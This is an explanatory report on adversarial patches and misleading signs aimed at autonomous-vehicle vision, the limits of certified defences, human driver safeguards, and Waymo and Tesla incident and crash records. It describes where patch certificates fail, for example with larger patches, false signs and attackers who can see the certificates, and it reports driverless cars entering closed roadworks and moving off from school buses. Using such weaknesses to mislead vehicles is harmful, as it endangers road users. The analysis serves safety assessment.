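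Suppose a pedestrian is on the left of the picture and a misleading poster is on the right. At least one line runs between them, and blanking everything to the right of it removes the poster. If the detector finds the pedestrian in what remains, no pattern on the poster can hide that person. But if a misleading patch is on the pedestrian's chest instead, every mask that removes it also removes much of the pedestrian, possibly leaving the detector only a head and shoulders.

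On two collections of ordinary photographs, ObjectSeeker guaranteed detection of 35% to 68% of objects when a patch covering 1% of the image was well away from them. When the patch could be on the object, the figure fell to between 12% and 23%. Detecting any part of the object counted as a success, so a stricter criterion would give lower figures. ObjectSeeker reduced detection quality on images without a patch by only about one percentage point.

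ObjectSeeker protects only against hiding attacks. It keeps an object even if the object appears in only one of the masked images, so it may have the same weakness to false objects as a car that brakes if either of two sensors detects something.

### What the certificates leave out

The most obvious limit is the size of the patch. If a 75-centimetre sign fills the picture, the patch in the traffic-sign study is a square about 12 centimetres wide. The guarantee does not cover a larger sticker, or several stickers like those Eykholt and colleagues used. PatchCleanser can allow for two patches by using pairs of masks, but its certified rate on a sample of ImageNet pictures then fell to 45.8%, from 63.2% for a single patch of the same total area. *MRCert* reports that two leading methods could not certify any image against two patches that each covered about 4.6% of it.

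Attackers don't have to stay within the limits of these certificates. Lyu and colleagues found in simulation that a small patch hid a vehicle from multi-camera models little better than normal paint did. Their own pattern covered the whole car, far more than any of these certificates allow. The certificates also don't cover shadows or long stretches of altered road.

Each certificate also applies to only one image, and engineers issue it using a clean image with a known label. The published rate is therefore an estimate for a collection of pictures, and the car gets no certificate for the sign it is approaching. *MRCert* proves that earlier masking methods can't certify an image once a patch has changed its label. Its own method, which checks combinations of up to four masks, certified 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet pictures when the patch covered about 0.5% of the image.

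A guarantee that software will detect a harmful patch is easier to obtain than a guarantee that it will give the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the detection guarantee to images whose masked versions receive different labels, which is a frequent problem with signs. But if the software can only detect that something is wrong, an attacker can still make the car stop.

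These checks take time. PatchCleanser's most accurate version needed about 0.67 seconds per image on the researchers' hardware. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time. Checking ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each. Several processors can share the work, and ObjectSeeker reached 25 images a second with eight of them.

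### From a proof about a model to a claim about a car

Saxena and colleagues proved that, for 60% of their 2,000 test images, no square patch of the stated size can change the label. To claim that a sticker won't make a car run a stop sign, a carmaker would need to show much more. The classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, so the proof doesn't cover cases where another part of the software fails to find the sign. The proof also assumes that a sticker changes only the pixels it covers, and the researchers tested only digital patches. Finally, the carmaker would need to show that the car reads the sign in time to stop, and then brakes.

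The rate for single images doesn't give the rate for a car's whole approach either. With a 60% chance of protection in each of ten images, the chance that none is protected would be about 0.01% if the images were independent, but 40% if they all passed or failed together.

A certificate also shows only that an output is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always produces the same label. No alteration can change its output, so every image gets a certificate, including those it labels wrongly. They warn that certificates may give users a false sense of security, and that an attacker who can see them may learn where to search for alterations that change the output.

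This matters most for false signs. Two production cars displayed pictures made by an image generator as traffic signs. The misleading design can fill the whole picture, rather than just a small patch on a real sign, so covering a small part of it may not change the false reading. Software that certifies images as the car drives could then certify the false sign.

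## What protects human drivers from the same tricks?

Human drivers rarely depend on a single sign or painted line. They know what kind of road they are on, often remember the route, watch other traffic and can usually tell when a sign makes no sense. These habits protect them from most of the tricks in the attack studies, but also make them overlook real signs. Human drivers are also vulnerable to different tricks.

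### What drivers use besides the sign

Drivers can often infer a sign's content from context. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Control Device Conspicuity* (2013), researchers recorded where people looked during a 55-kilometre drive in the United States. Drivers glanced at only about 20% of speed limit signs, yet they knew the limit about 80% of the time. They may have seen some signs from the corner of an eye, remembered earlier ones or judged the limit from the road itself. Tape that turns 35 into 85 has little effect on a driver who already knows the limit is 35 mph.

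Drivers also learn where to look. *Self-explaining roads* (Theeuwes, 2021) reviews experiments in which experienced drivers searched road scenes for a cyclist, a pedestrian or a traffic sign. They were faster and more accurate when the object was in its usual place. When it was in an unusual place, as when a sign was on the wrong side of the road, they often said it wasn't there. Expectation therefore helps people ignore a false sign in an odd place, but it can also make them miss a real one.

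Drivers on a familiar route rely partly on memory instead of looking. Martens's *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations in Driving* describes a study in which 28 people drove an 18-kilometre route, or watched it on video, twelve times over three days. With each day, they spent less time looking at objects along the road. Someone who has stopped at a junction a hundred times will probably stop there even if a sticker covers the sign.

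Drivers watch other road users too, though selectively. In a field study that Theeuwes cites, hidden cameras recorded drivers approaching roundabouts in Finland, Sweden and Denmark. The drivers turned their heads mainly to the left, where traffic usually came from, whether or not anything was coming. Many did not turn towards a cyclist arriving from the right, and those drivers typically failed to give way.

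People reject strange images more easily than subtle alterations, and many missed the change to McAfee's speed limit sign. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people could often predict the wrong label a machine would give to an image designed to fool it, so they could tell what the image resembled without believing it. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of this to educated guessing from colours and other superficial features. When the researchers controlled for such guessing, agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance.

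The evidence that drivers slow down when unsure is only indirect. *Women drivers' behavior in well-known versus less familiar locations* reports that women in the study sped less and broke fewer rules in places they knew less well. The researchers relate this to risk homeostasis, the theory that drivers adjust their behaviour to keep the danger they feel near a level they accept. If the theory is right, fear of injury makes people careful on a strange road, but they become careless on one that feels safe. The effect of fear alone is hard to measure because researchers can't expose drivers to real danger.

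An automated driving system can have some equivalent of each safeguard.

| Human safeguard | Nearest equivalent in an automated system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context and expectation | Patterns learned from recorded drives | An attacker's pattern can outweigh them |
| Memory of the route | A detailed map and stored signs | The road may have changed |
| Watching other road users | Tracking of nearby vehicles and records of past drives | Other cars may run the same software |
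| Recognising a damaged or absurd sign | Attack detectors and checks on whether text is relevant | New attacks may evade them |
| Slowing when unsure | Gradual braking, or a stop in a minimal risk condition | A confident error triggers neither |
| Fear of injury | Penalties for predicted collisions in the planning software | They have no effect on a danger that perception misses |

A self-driving car can have a better memory than a person, because a good map covers every road in its operational design domain, including roads a human driver would be seeing for the first time. Recognising absurdity is probably the hardest human safeguard to copy, because it takes a general understanding of roads. A person can doubt an 85 mph limit outside a school without any training on altered signs.

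### Signs that people look at and still miss

Drivers can look at a sign and still act on what they expected to see. In one experiment Martens describes, people drove the same simulated route 24 times. On the last drive, a new sign and new road markings required them to give way at a junction where they had always had priority. They glanced at the sign, but only 2 of 12 drivers reacted at all.

In another simulator experiment, a road became no-entry after 19 drives, and some people drove into it despite the sign. Drivers made the same mistake on their first trip, apparently because the road looked like one they could enter, so familiarity was not the only reason. An extra yellow sign reduced errors, but only a spoken warning inside the car stopped everyone from entering.

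Drivers recall warning signs even less well than speed limits. The Federal Highway Administration found that drivers seldom glanced at warning signs and could recall only about half of them two seconds after passing. But a driver who forgets a sign for a bend may still slow down on seeing the bend, so the finding doesn't mean that drivers ignored half of the hazards. Recall is closer to component-level success than to system-level success, and it should be interpreted as cautiously as component-level results for machines.

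However, some failures do affect the whole vehicle. Theeuwes cites an analysis of recorded crashes in which about 34% of the drivers did not react before impact. *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss* (2022) suggests one possible cause. When researchers changed the scene at a simulated junction while drivers were looking the other way, even those with normal sight sometimes failed to notice.

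### The fallen stop sign near Tampa

Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, a car carrying three 18-year-olds entered a rural crossroads in Hillsborough County, near Tampa, Florida. A lorry on the other road hit it, killing all three. Investigators found the stop sign for the car's road lying on the ground, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Miller v. State* (2001).

Police soon heard that Thomas Miller, Christopher Cole and Nissa Baillie, aged 19 and 20, had been stealing road signs nearby. They admitted taking about 20 signs, "for a rush" as Cole put it, but consistently denied touching this one. The Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997) reported that there were no fingerprints on the sign and no eyewitnesses. Prosecutors argued that the three had pulled the sign up, got scared when a car approached and left it by the road.

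The case depended on the date of the thefts. Evidence at the trial suggested that the sign was still standing the day before the crash, but the defendants and a prosecution witness said the thefts happened several days earlier. Only a friend of the defendants dated the thefts late enough to explain the missing sign, testifying that he believed they had said "the day before". In May 1997 a jury convicted all three of manslaughter and grand theft. The Spokesman-Review reported that the judge told Cole he did not believe any of them had meant to cause a death. The judge sentenced each of them to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15.

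In February 2001 the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed Miller's manslaughter convictions and ordered a new trial. The prosecutor had twice told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain" about the date, which overstated what he had said. She had also encouraged jurors to judge Miller's honesty from his eye movements, treating a deputy's remarks on body language as expert evidence. The court held that these errors were enough to reverse the verdict in a case this close. One of the three judges also concluded that the evidence should never have gone to the jury. The court reversed the other manslaughter convictions on the same grounds in *Cole v. State* (2001) and *Baillie v. State* (2001).

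The friend had by then withdrawn his testimony. According to the US National Registry of Exonerations, he said he had lied because the prosecutor threatened him, which she denied. Other witnesses said the sign had been down for days. Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges on 21 May 2001, and the three did community service for the thefts. How the sign came down remains unclear. One motorist had testified that he saw a lorry reverse towards it the day before the crash and found the sign on the ground when he came back after lunch.

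A missing sign misleads people as well as software, so it isn't an adversarial change. But it does show that a small change can misdirect a human driver, and that whoever makes it doesn't need to know how the driver's brain works. Most people who crossed while the sign was down came to no harm. Some presumably knew the junction, and others were lucky that nothing was coming.

A self-driving car with an up-to-date map would have had a record of the stop sign, but one relying on its camera for signs would have been in much the same position as the three teenagers, unless it detected the lorry in time. A fleet could also have reported the missing sign automatically. The Los Angeles Times reported that at least 11 trial witnesses had noticed the sign on the ground in the 24 hours before the crash and told no one. A county engineer estimated that vandals, thieves and collisions had damaged or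 removed a quarter of all the road signs ever put up in the area.

### Markings that make a road feel faster

Road engineers sometimes mislead drivers on purpose. They paint lines or chevrons across a lane at shrinking intervals, so that a driver at constant speed passes them more and more often and feels as if the car is speeding up. *Investigating the influence of visuospatial stimuli on driver's speed perception* (2023) cites an earlier study in which such markings cut average speeds by up to 4 mph (about 6.5 km/h).

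The effect can wear off. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Converging Chevron Pavement Markings*, Hunter, Guin and colleagues (2010) measured speeds on two motorway ramps in Atlanta before engineers painted chevrons and at intervals for nine months afterwards, and compared them with two ramps that had no chevrons. Drivers slowed most in the first days, then gradually returned towards their old speeds. By the ninth month, the difference was less than about 1 to 2 mph. An earlier trial in Wisconsin had found a drop of 15 mph after 18 months, so drivers don't adapt equally everywhere.

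Crashes on the Atlanta ramps fell much more than speeds did. *Safety Performance Evaluation of Converging Chevron Pavement Markings* (Hunter, Rodgers and Pratyaksa, 2014), a later analysis, estimated that the chevrons had reduced crashes on the curved part of the ramps by between 31% and 55%, depending on the comparison ramps. The uncertainty was large enough that the true reduction could have been as small as 5%. The earlier report had suggested that the markings might alert inattentive drivers without slowing everyone else.

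The chevrons are the closest human equivalent to a misleading road pattern, because they exploit the way people judge speed. But their effect was modest, and the drivers adjusted to it on their own. A neural network with fixed settings will make the same mistake every time it passes the same pattern under the same conditions.

### Images that influence a forced choice

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether images designed to fool neural networks also affect people. They altered photographs so that ten networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. Before giving the images to the networks, they blurred them away from the centre, roughly as the human eye does. The alterations were visible, changing colour values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

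The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that cut short further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, the researchers used the same alterations turned upside down, which had almost no effect on networks. If people made more errors with the upright alterations, added noise alone could not explain the difference.

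In the cat and dog test, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on altered pictures than on plain ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the control pictures. When neither answer was correct, such as when people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, they leaned towards the answer the alteration favoured. With unlimited time, however, people generally still recognised the original object.

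Several of the same researchers later tested longer viewing. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, begin by reporting a brief-viewing experiment that appears to be the one from 2018. They report an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the control pictures.

In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The alterations were much fainter, from 2 to 16 steps on the colour scale. Participants had to choose which version looked more like, say, a cat, even when both showed an omelette. On average, they chose the version that the networks rated as the closer match about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

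With the faintest alteration, in one of these experiments, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in designing the images made it 85.3% of the time. A simple calculation makes the gap clearer. Suppose that the alteration decides the answer in a share q of cases and that the rest are coin tosses. Then

predicted choices = q + (1 − q) / 2

For people, 52% gives q = 4%. For the network, 85.3% gives q = 71%.

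Even the 4% are not misreadings. Someone who says one omelette looks slightly more like a cat still sees two omelettes. The experiments made people choose between nearly identical pictures because the effect is too weak to show up otherwise. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what was in a single altered picture.

A driver would have to see a different sign to misread a stop sign, as Eykholt and colleagues' classifier did when it labelled a stop sign as a speed limit. A slight bias in a forced choice doesn't produce that kind of error, and a driver who is unsure can look again. At 50 km/h, a car moves less than a metre in 63 milliseconds, so an approaching driver usually has time for many looks of that length. The experiments show that people and networks share some sensitivities, but they used pictures on a screen, mostly of animals and household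 objects, so we can't predict from them how a tired driver would react to an altered sign at night.

### Many different mistakes or one shared mistake

A trick that fools one driver may have no effect on another, because human errors vary from driver to driver. *Highly automated driving* (2025) found that working memory was the best predictor of whether people avoided a collision when they had to take over from an automated car, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. The study of changing junctions also found wide differences between individuals.

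Cars that run the same software are more alike than human drivers are. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass each of 1,000 altered signs. If human drivers each have a 0.1% chance of misreading each sign, they will make about 1,000 errors, or roughly one per sign. If a fleet reads 999 of the signs perfectly but misreads the last one every time, it will also make 1,000 errors, all in one place. An average such as a crash rate would be the same in both cases, but an attacker would much prefer to target the fleet.

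The difference between cars and human drivers is less sharp in practice. Light and distance vary, so even identical cars won't make identical mistakes. Many people also make the same mistake when a road misleads them in the same way, as in the no-entry experiment. But people who share an expectation still differ in attention, speed and memory, so some of them will notice the problem.

Self-driving fleets have the advantage over human drivers once someone has found the problem. An operator can tell every car that same day to avoid a junction, and send them new software later. Road authorities can't update human drivers this way, so they have to change the road or wait for people to learn.

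The advantage holds only if the company acts and a repair is possible. Tesla declined to fix the older cars that misread McAfee's taped sign. An operator can easily block one junction, but until it has a general repair, an attacker can move the same pattern to another.

### Can a driver catch the car's mistake?

Driver assistance leaves all the human safeguards in place, provided that the person is using them. Most of the evidence on how fast people can step in comes from takeover studies, in which a car signals its occupant to resume driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of these studies, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 published cases, although study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average was 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers.

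After taking over from a self-driving system, a person still needs time to get the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) found that in 540 simulated takeovers, people took 3.12 seconds on average to respond and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 100 metres in those seven seconds.

How quickly a driver takes over depends heavily on attention. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) notes that people generally take longer if they have been doing something else. A driver using a Level 2 system is supposed to be watching the road, so they should take over faster than someone reading a message. But it is hard to keep watching a system that almost never goes wrong, and the better it works, the less practice the driver gets at correcting it.

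A misled car also gives no warning. When its software follows a false lane line, the first sign of trouble is the movement of the steering wheel or the car itself. In takeover experiments, drivers usually get a request to take control, even in emergencies. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023), for example, gave drivers 3 or 5 seconds.

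How long the driver then has depends on how sharply the car turns. If it starts out straight in the middle of its lane, the time until it reaches the line is

t = √(2m / a)

where m is the gap between the side of the car and the line, and a is the sideways acceleration. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has a gap of 0.85 metres on each side.

| Sideways acceleration | Time to reach the line |
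|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s² (a slow drift) | 2.6 seconds |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.8 seconds |
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 seconds |
| 2 m/s² (a sharp swerve) | 0.9 seconds |

An attentive driver with both hands on the wheel could probably correct the slow drift and might correct the intermediate cases. Few people could keep the car in its lane during the sharp swerve, which takes about as long as the lane departures that Sato and colleagues simulated. If the next lane is empty, a driver who crosses the line may still have time to steer back without a collision. But steering back takes time, and a startled driver may steer too far.

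These estimates use reaction times from takeover studies, which don't measure how quickly a supervising driver counters an unexpected swerve. Drivers could react faster or slower than those studies' averages. Tesla's argument that a driver can always override the car is therefore reasonable for slow errors but unproven for sudden ones. A wrong speed usually leaves the driver more time to react, as it did for McAfee's tester.

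## What has happened on public roads?

Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States, has a much lower injury rate than human drivers in the same cities. Its cars have also repeatedly driven past signs and cones into closed motorway lanes. Neither fact is strong evidence of how well the cars would handle deliberate attempts to mislead them.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers have compared its cars with human drivers in a series of peer-reviewed studies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. Over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, the cars' rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

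Waymo now updates the comparison on a public data page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
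| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, and about 180 with any injury, compared with about 1,020 expected. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

The researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out motorways. They then made two adjustments that matter for the result. Because crash rates are higher in the dense parts of a city, they weighted each area by Waymo's mileage there. They also allowed for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the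 police, whereas a driverless operator has to report all of its own.

To correct for this, the researchers in effect divided the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without that step, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags don't include this correction.

### An independent count and its critics

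The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison and dealt with unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

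That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

The two comparisons use very different human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.49 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 3.77, probably in large part because of Waymo's two adjustments. Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 is 55% below even the lower human figure. The two rates cover different years, and the comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. The choice of benchmark therefore changes the size of Waymo's advantage a good deal but doesn't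 remove it.

Another objection is that many of the cars are empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer about crashes per mile, but empty miles still add traffic.

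The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a fleet safe. A study of insurance claims used a somewhat stricter test by also comparing Waymo with drivers of recent cars that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general. But drivers of recent cars can be drunk or distracted too. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also have reservations because Waymo's data come only from urban roads it has mapped in advance.

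These figures show no sign that Waymo's cars get hit from behind more often than other cars, despite the fear that driverless cars will stop needlessly. Waymo's injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another are 48% below the benchmark. That is the smallest reduction for any type of crash Waymo lists, and these crashes make up about half of its injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than into the back of a human-driven car, although the margin of error just includes no difference.

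### What other companies publish

US federal rules don't require companies to report how far their driverless cars travel. Teoh and colleagues found that operators other than Waymo release little mileage data or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Cruise, a former competitor owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study, and Waymo had 64, but we can't tell which fleet was safer from those numbers without Cruise's mileage.

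Tesla publishes crash figures for cars using its driver assistance, but a human supervises the car and may prevent a crash the software was about to cause. The figures therefore can't show how the same software would drive alone. Waymo's record can't show this either, because Tesla's robotaxis use different software and rely on cameras.

### A worn line in Mountain View

Misdirection has already contributed to a death, even without an attacker. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling along Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. At a left exit, the car steered out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the exit and the main road. It sped up towards its cruise-control setting and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), killing the driver, Walter Huang.

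In its 2020 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, attributed the steering error to the limitations of Autopilot's vision software. It discussed the worn lane markings at the split, which may have made the gore look like a lane. It also blamed Huang's distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and his over-reliance on Autopilot. The car had detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. An earlier collision had crushed the barrier's crash cushion and nobody had replaced it, which made the impact worse.

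In Huang's crash, the software followed a false path and depended on the driver to correct it, as it did in Tencent Keen Security Lab's sticker test a year later. Tesla responded to that test by saying that a driver can always override Autopilot, but Huang had already died in a crash in which he did not override it. He had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier before, and on those trips he had corrected it, so an attentive driver could evidently catch this particular error.

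### Closed lanes, school buses and floods

Waymo's cars, which have lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, have also made mistakes where someone had changed the road. On 11 April 2026, one drove past signs closing a slip road in Phoenix and into planned motorway roadworks. Five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and into active roadworks.

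NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, gives two possible reasons. The software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, which would be a perception error. Or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, which would be a planning error that better sensors would not have prevented.

One passenger told a television station that his car had accelerated to about 70 mph (113 km/h) along a closed lane, towards what looked like lorries and police. He said that passengers "can't jump into the seat" and that nobody answered when he and his fiancée called for help (The Washington Times, 2026).

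Waymo restricted motorway driving and recalled all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on a motorway without a driver. By 29 June, all of them had new software that recognised roadworks better, gave roadworks higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside them. Waymo also enabled its remote staff to do more for a car that had entered a closure.

Despite the repair, three Waymos entered another active closure on 5 November, on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's motorways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department also cited a Waymo that had tried to get past police officers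 who were slowing traffic. Waymo said that the incident on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also restricted its motorway driving in other states.

Waymo then issued two more recalls. Chen (2026) reports one of them in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. When Waymo filed the recalls, it was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

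Those cones and signs had an effect similar to what an attacker would want, though nobody had designed them to fool a car. Five cars on one day and seven on another made the same kind of mistake. The new software reached the whole fleet within two weeks, but a similar error occurred after about four months.

These incidents barely affect Waymo's published safety record. Its comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and speeding through roadworks without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash.

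Other recalls also involved cars that detected what was in front of them and still responded wrongly:

- Cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were stopping, set off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes that Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up buses.
- On faster roads, cars that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

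Earlier recalls followed low-speed collisions with gates, chains and telephone poles (The American Bazaar, 2026). Lidar should be good at detecting a telephone pole, so a car with several kinds of sensor can evidently still hit an object those sensors are well suited to detect. Such mishaps have led federal officials to start work on rules for how driverless cars must behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

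### Cones, T-shirts and fire

People have also interfered with driverless cars on purpose, mostly by crude means. In July 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The activists could stop a car this way without knowing anything about its software, and it stayed where it was until someone took the cone off.

A cone on a bonnet isn't an adversarial change, because people can see at once that something is wrong. A human driver would get out and remove it, but the car can't, and stopping is a reasonable response to a large object in front of its sensors. The activists still immobilised cars, as some security researchers have done in simulation with optimised patterns.

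A false stop sign can have a similar effect. A video posted online shows Waymo cars stopping for a man at the roadside in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign. He was standing close to the traffic, so the cars may have been reacting partly to a pedestrian. If they were responding to the shirt, the video shows a false sign affecting how a driverless car drives, not only what a dashboard displays.

Some of the interference has been violent. The New York Times reported in 2018 that people in Chandler, Arizona, had attacked Waymo's test vans at least 21 times in two years, slashing tyres and throwing stones. A crowd in San Francisco set fire to an empty Waymo in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

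Many people are hostile to these cars, but they can stop or damage one with a cone or a stone and don't need a carefully designed sticker. Adversarial changes would appeal more to someone who wanted to cause a crash without being noticed, and incidents involving cones and arson are weak evidence of how many such people there are.

### How many miles it takes to measure a death rate

A record without deaths can show that a fleet is safe only if the fleet has driven far enough. Suppose that deaths occur at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then

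e^(−rn)

If r were high enough to make this chance less than 5%, a record without deaths would be good evidence that the true rate is lower than r. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate that still fits the record, with 95% confidence, is

r = 3 / n

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles. By the formula, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death to show that its rate is below 1.2. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a rate of 1.09, they arrived at 275 million miles, which they calculated would take 100 cars more than twelve years of continuous driving.

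Fleets have since grown much faster than that example assumed. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later. At that pace, Waymo would drive 250 million miles in about 15 months.

Waymo has driven more than 250 million miles but has not passed the test, because that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes people killed in crashes that someone else caused. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the required distance rises to about 395 million miles. With two deaths, it is about 525 million. Waymo states that it has not yet driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal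 crashes.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles covered by the IIHS study, but that record is too short to prove much. Human drivers in the study's sample were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 for every 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have no fatal crashes in 50 million miles about one time in three.

The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, and the latest version has driven only some of them. Pooling the miles is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last, but a new version can still contain an old fault, as happened with the closed lanes.

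### Why the record reveals little about attacks

The record is even less informative about attacks, whose frequency depends on what people decide to do. The rate of crashes they cause is roughly

adversarial changes met per mile × share of those changes that cause a crash

Crash data can measure only the product. If it is close to zero, the car may be very hard to fool, or hardly anyone may have tried. Suppose that in all its miles a fleet had passed ten adversarial changes and responded correctly to each. The 95% upper bound on the share that cause a crash would be

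1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

If the fleet had passed none, the share could be anything up to 100%, however many millions of miles it had driven.

The number of attempts can also change quickly, since someone who had no reason to try this in 2020 might have one in 2027. In 2020, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 74,000 miles in Phoenix, so an attacker could have waited a long time for one to pass. The cars are now common in several cities, and image generators and language models can now help design an attack.

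Adversarial changes have been rare so far, which is some evidence that they will stay rare. Driverless taxis have operated for years in San Francisco, where some people dislike them enough to set fire to them. If adversarial changes were both easy and attractive, more people would probably have tried them openly by now, if only to make a video. This reasoning applies to pranksters and protesters, but not to a patient attacker, who might wait for a more valuable target or a larger fleet.

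The public crash data also can't show whether an adversarial change has ever injured anyone. Companies send NHTSA a short written account of each crash, but Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all of these accounts had passages blacked out and some were blacked out completely. An investigator who wasn't looking for a sticker might also record a crash it caused as an ordinary lane departure. The cars' video would be much better evidence because it could show what was on the road or the sign, but the operator holds it.

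Without waiting for an attacker, researchers can measure the share of adversarial changes that succeed by testing a complete car against them on a closed track. If the car responded correctly to 300 different changes, the same 3/n rule would put the upper bound on that share at about 1%, though only for changes similar to those tested.

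## What do laws and standards require now?

No major regulator appears to require a self-driving car to pass a test with an altered sign or road marking. Most rules impose a general duty of safety, which covers such tampering only if the manufacturer, an assessor or a court treats it as foreseeable. A few texts mention manipulated sensors or inputs, but they are voluntary, apply to cars only indirectly or concern another kind of manipulation.

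### Two United Nations texts with different legal force

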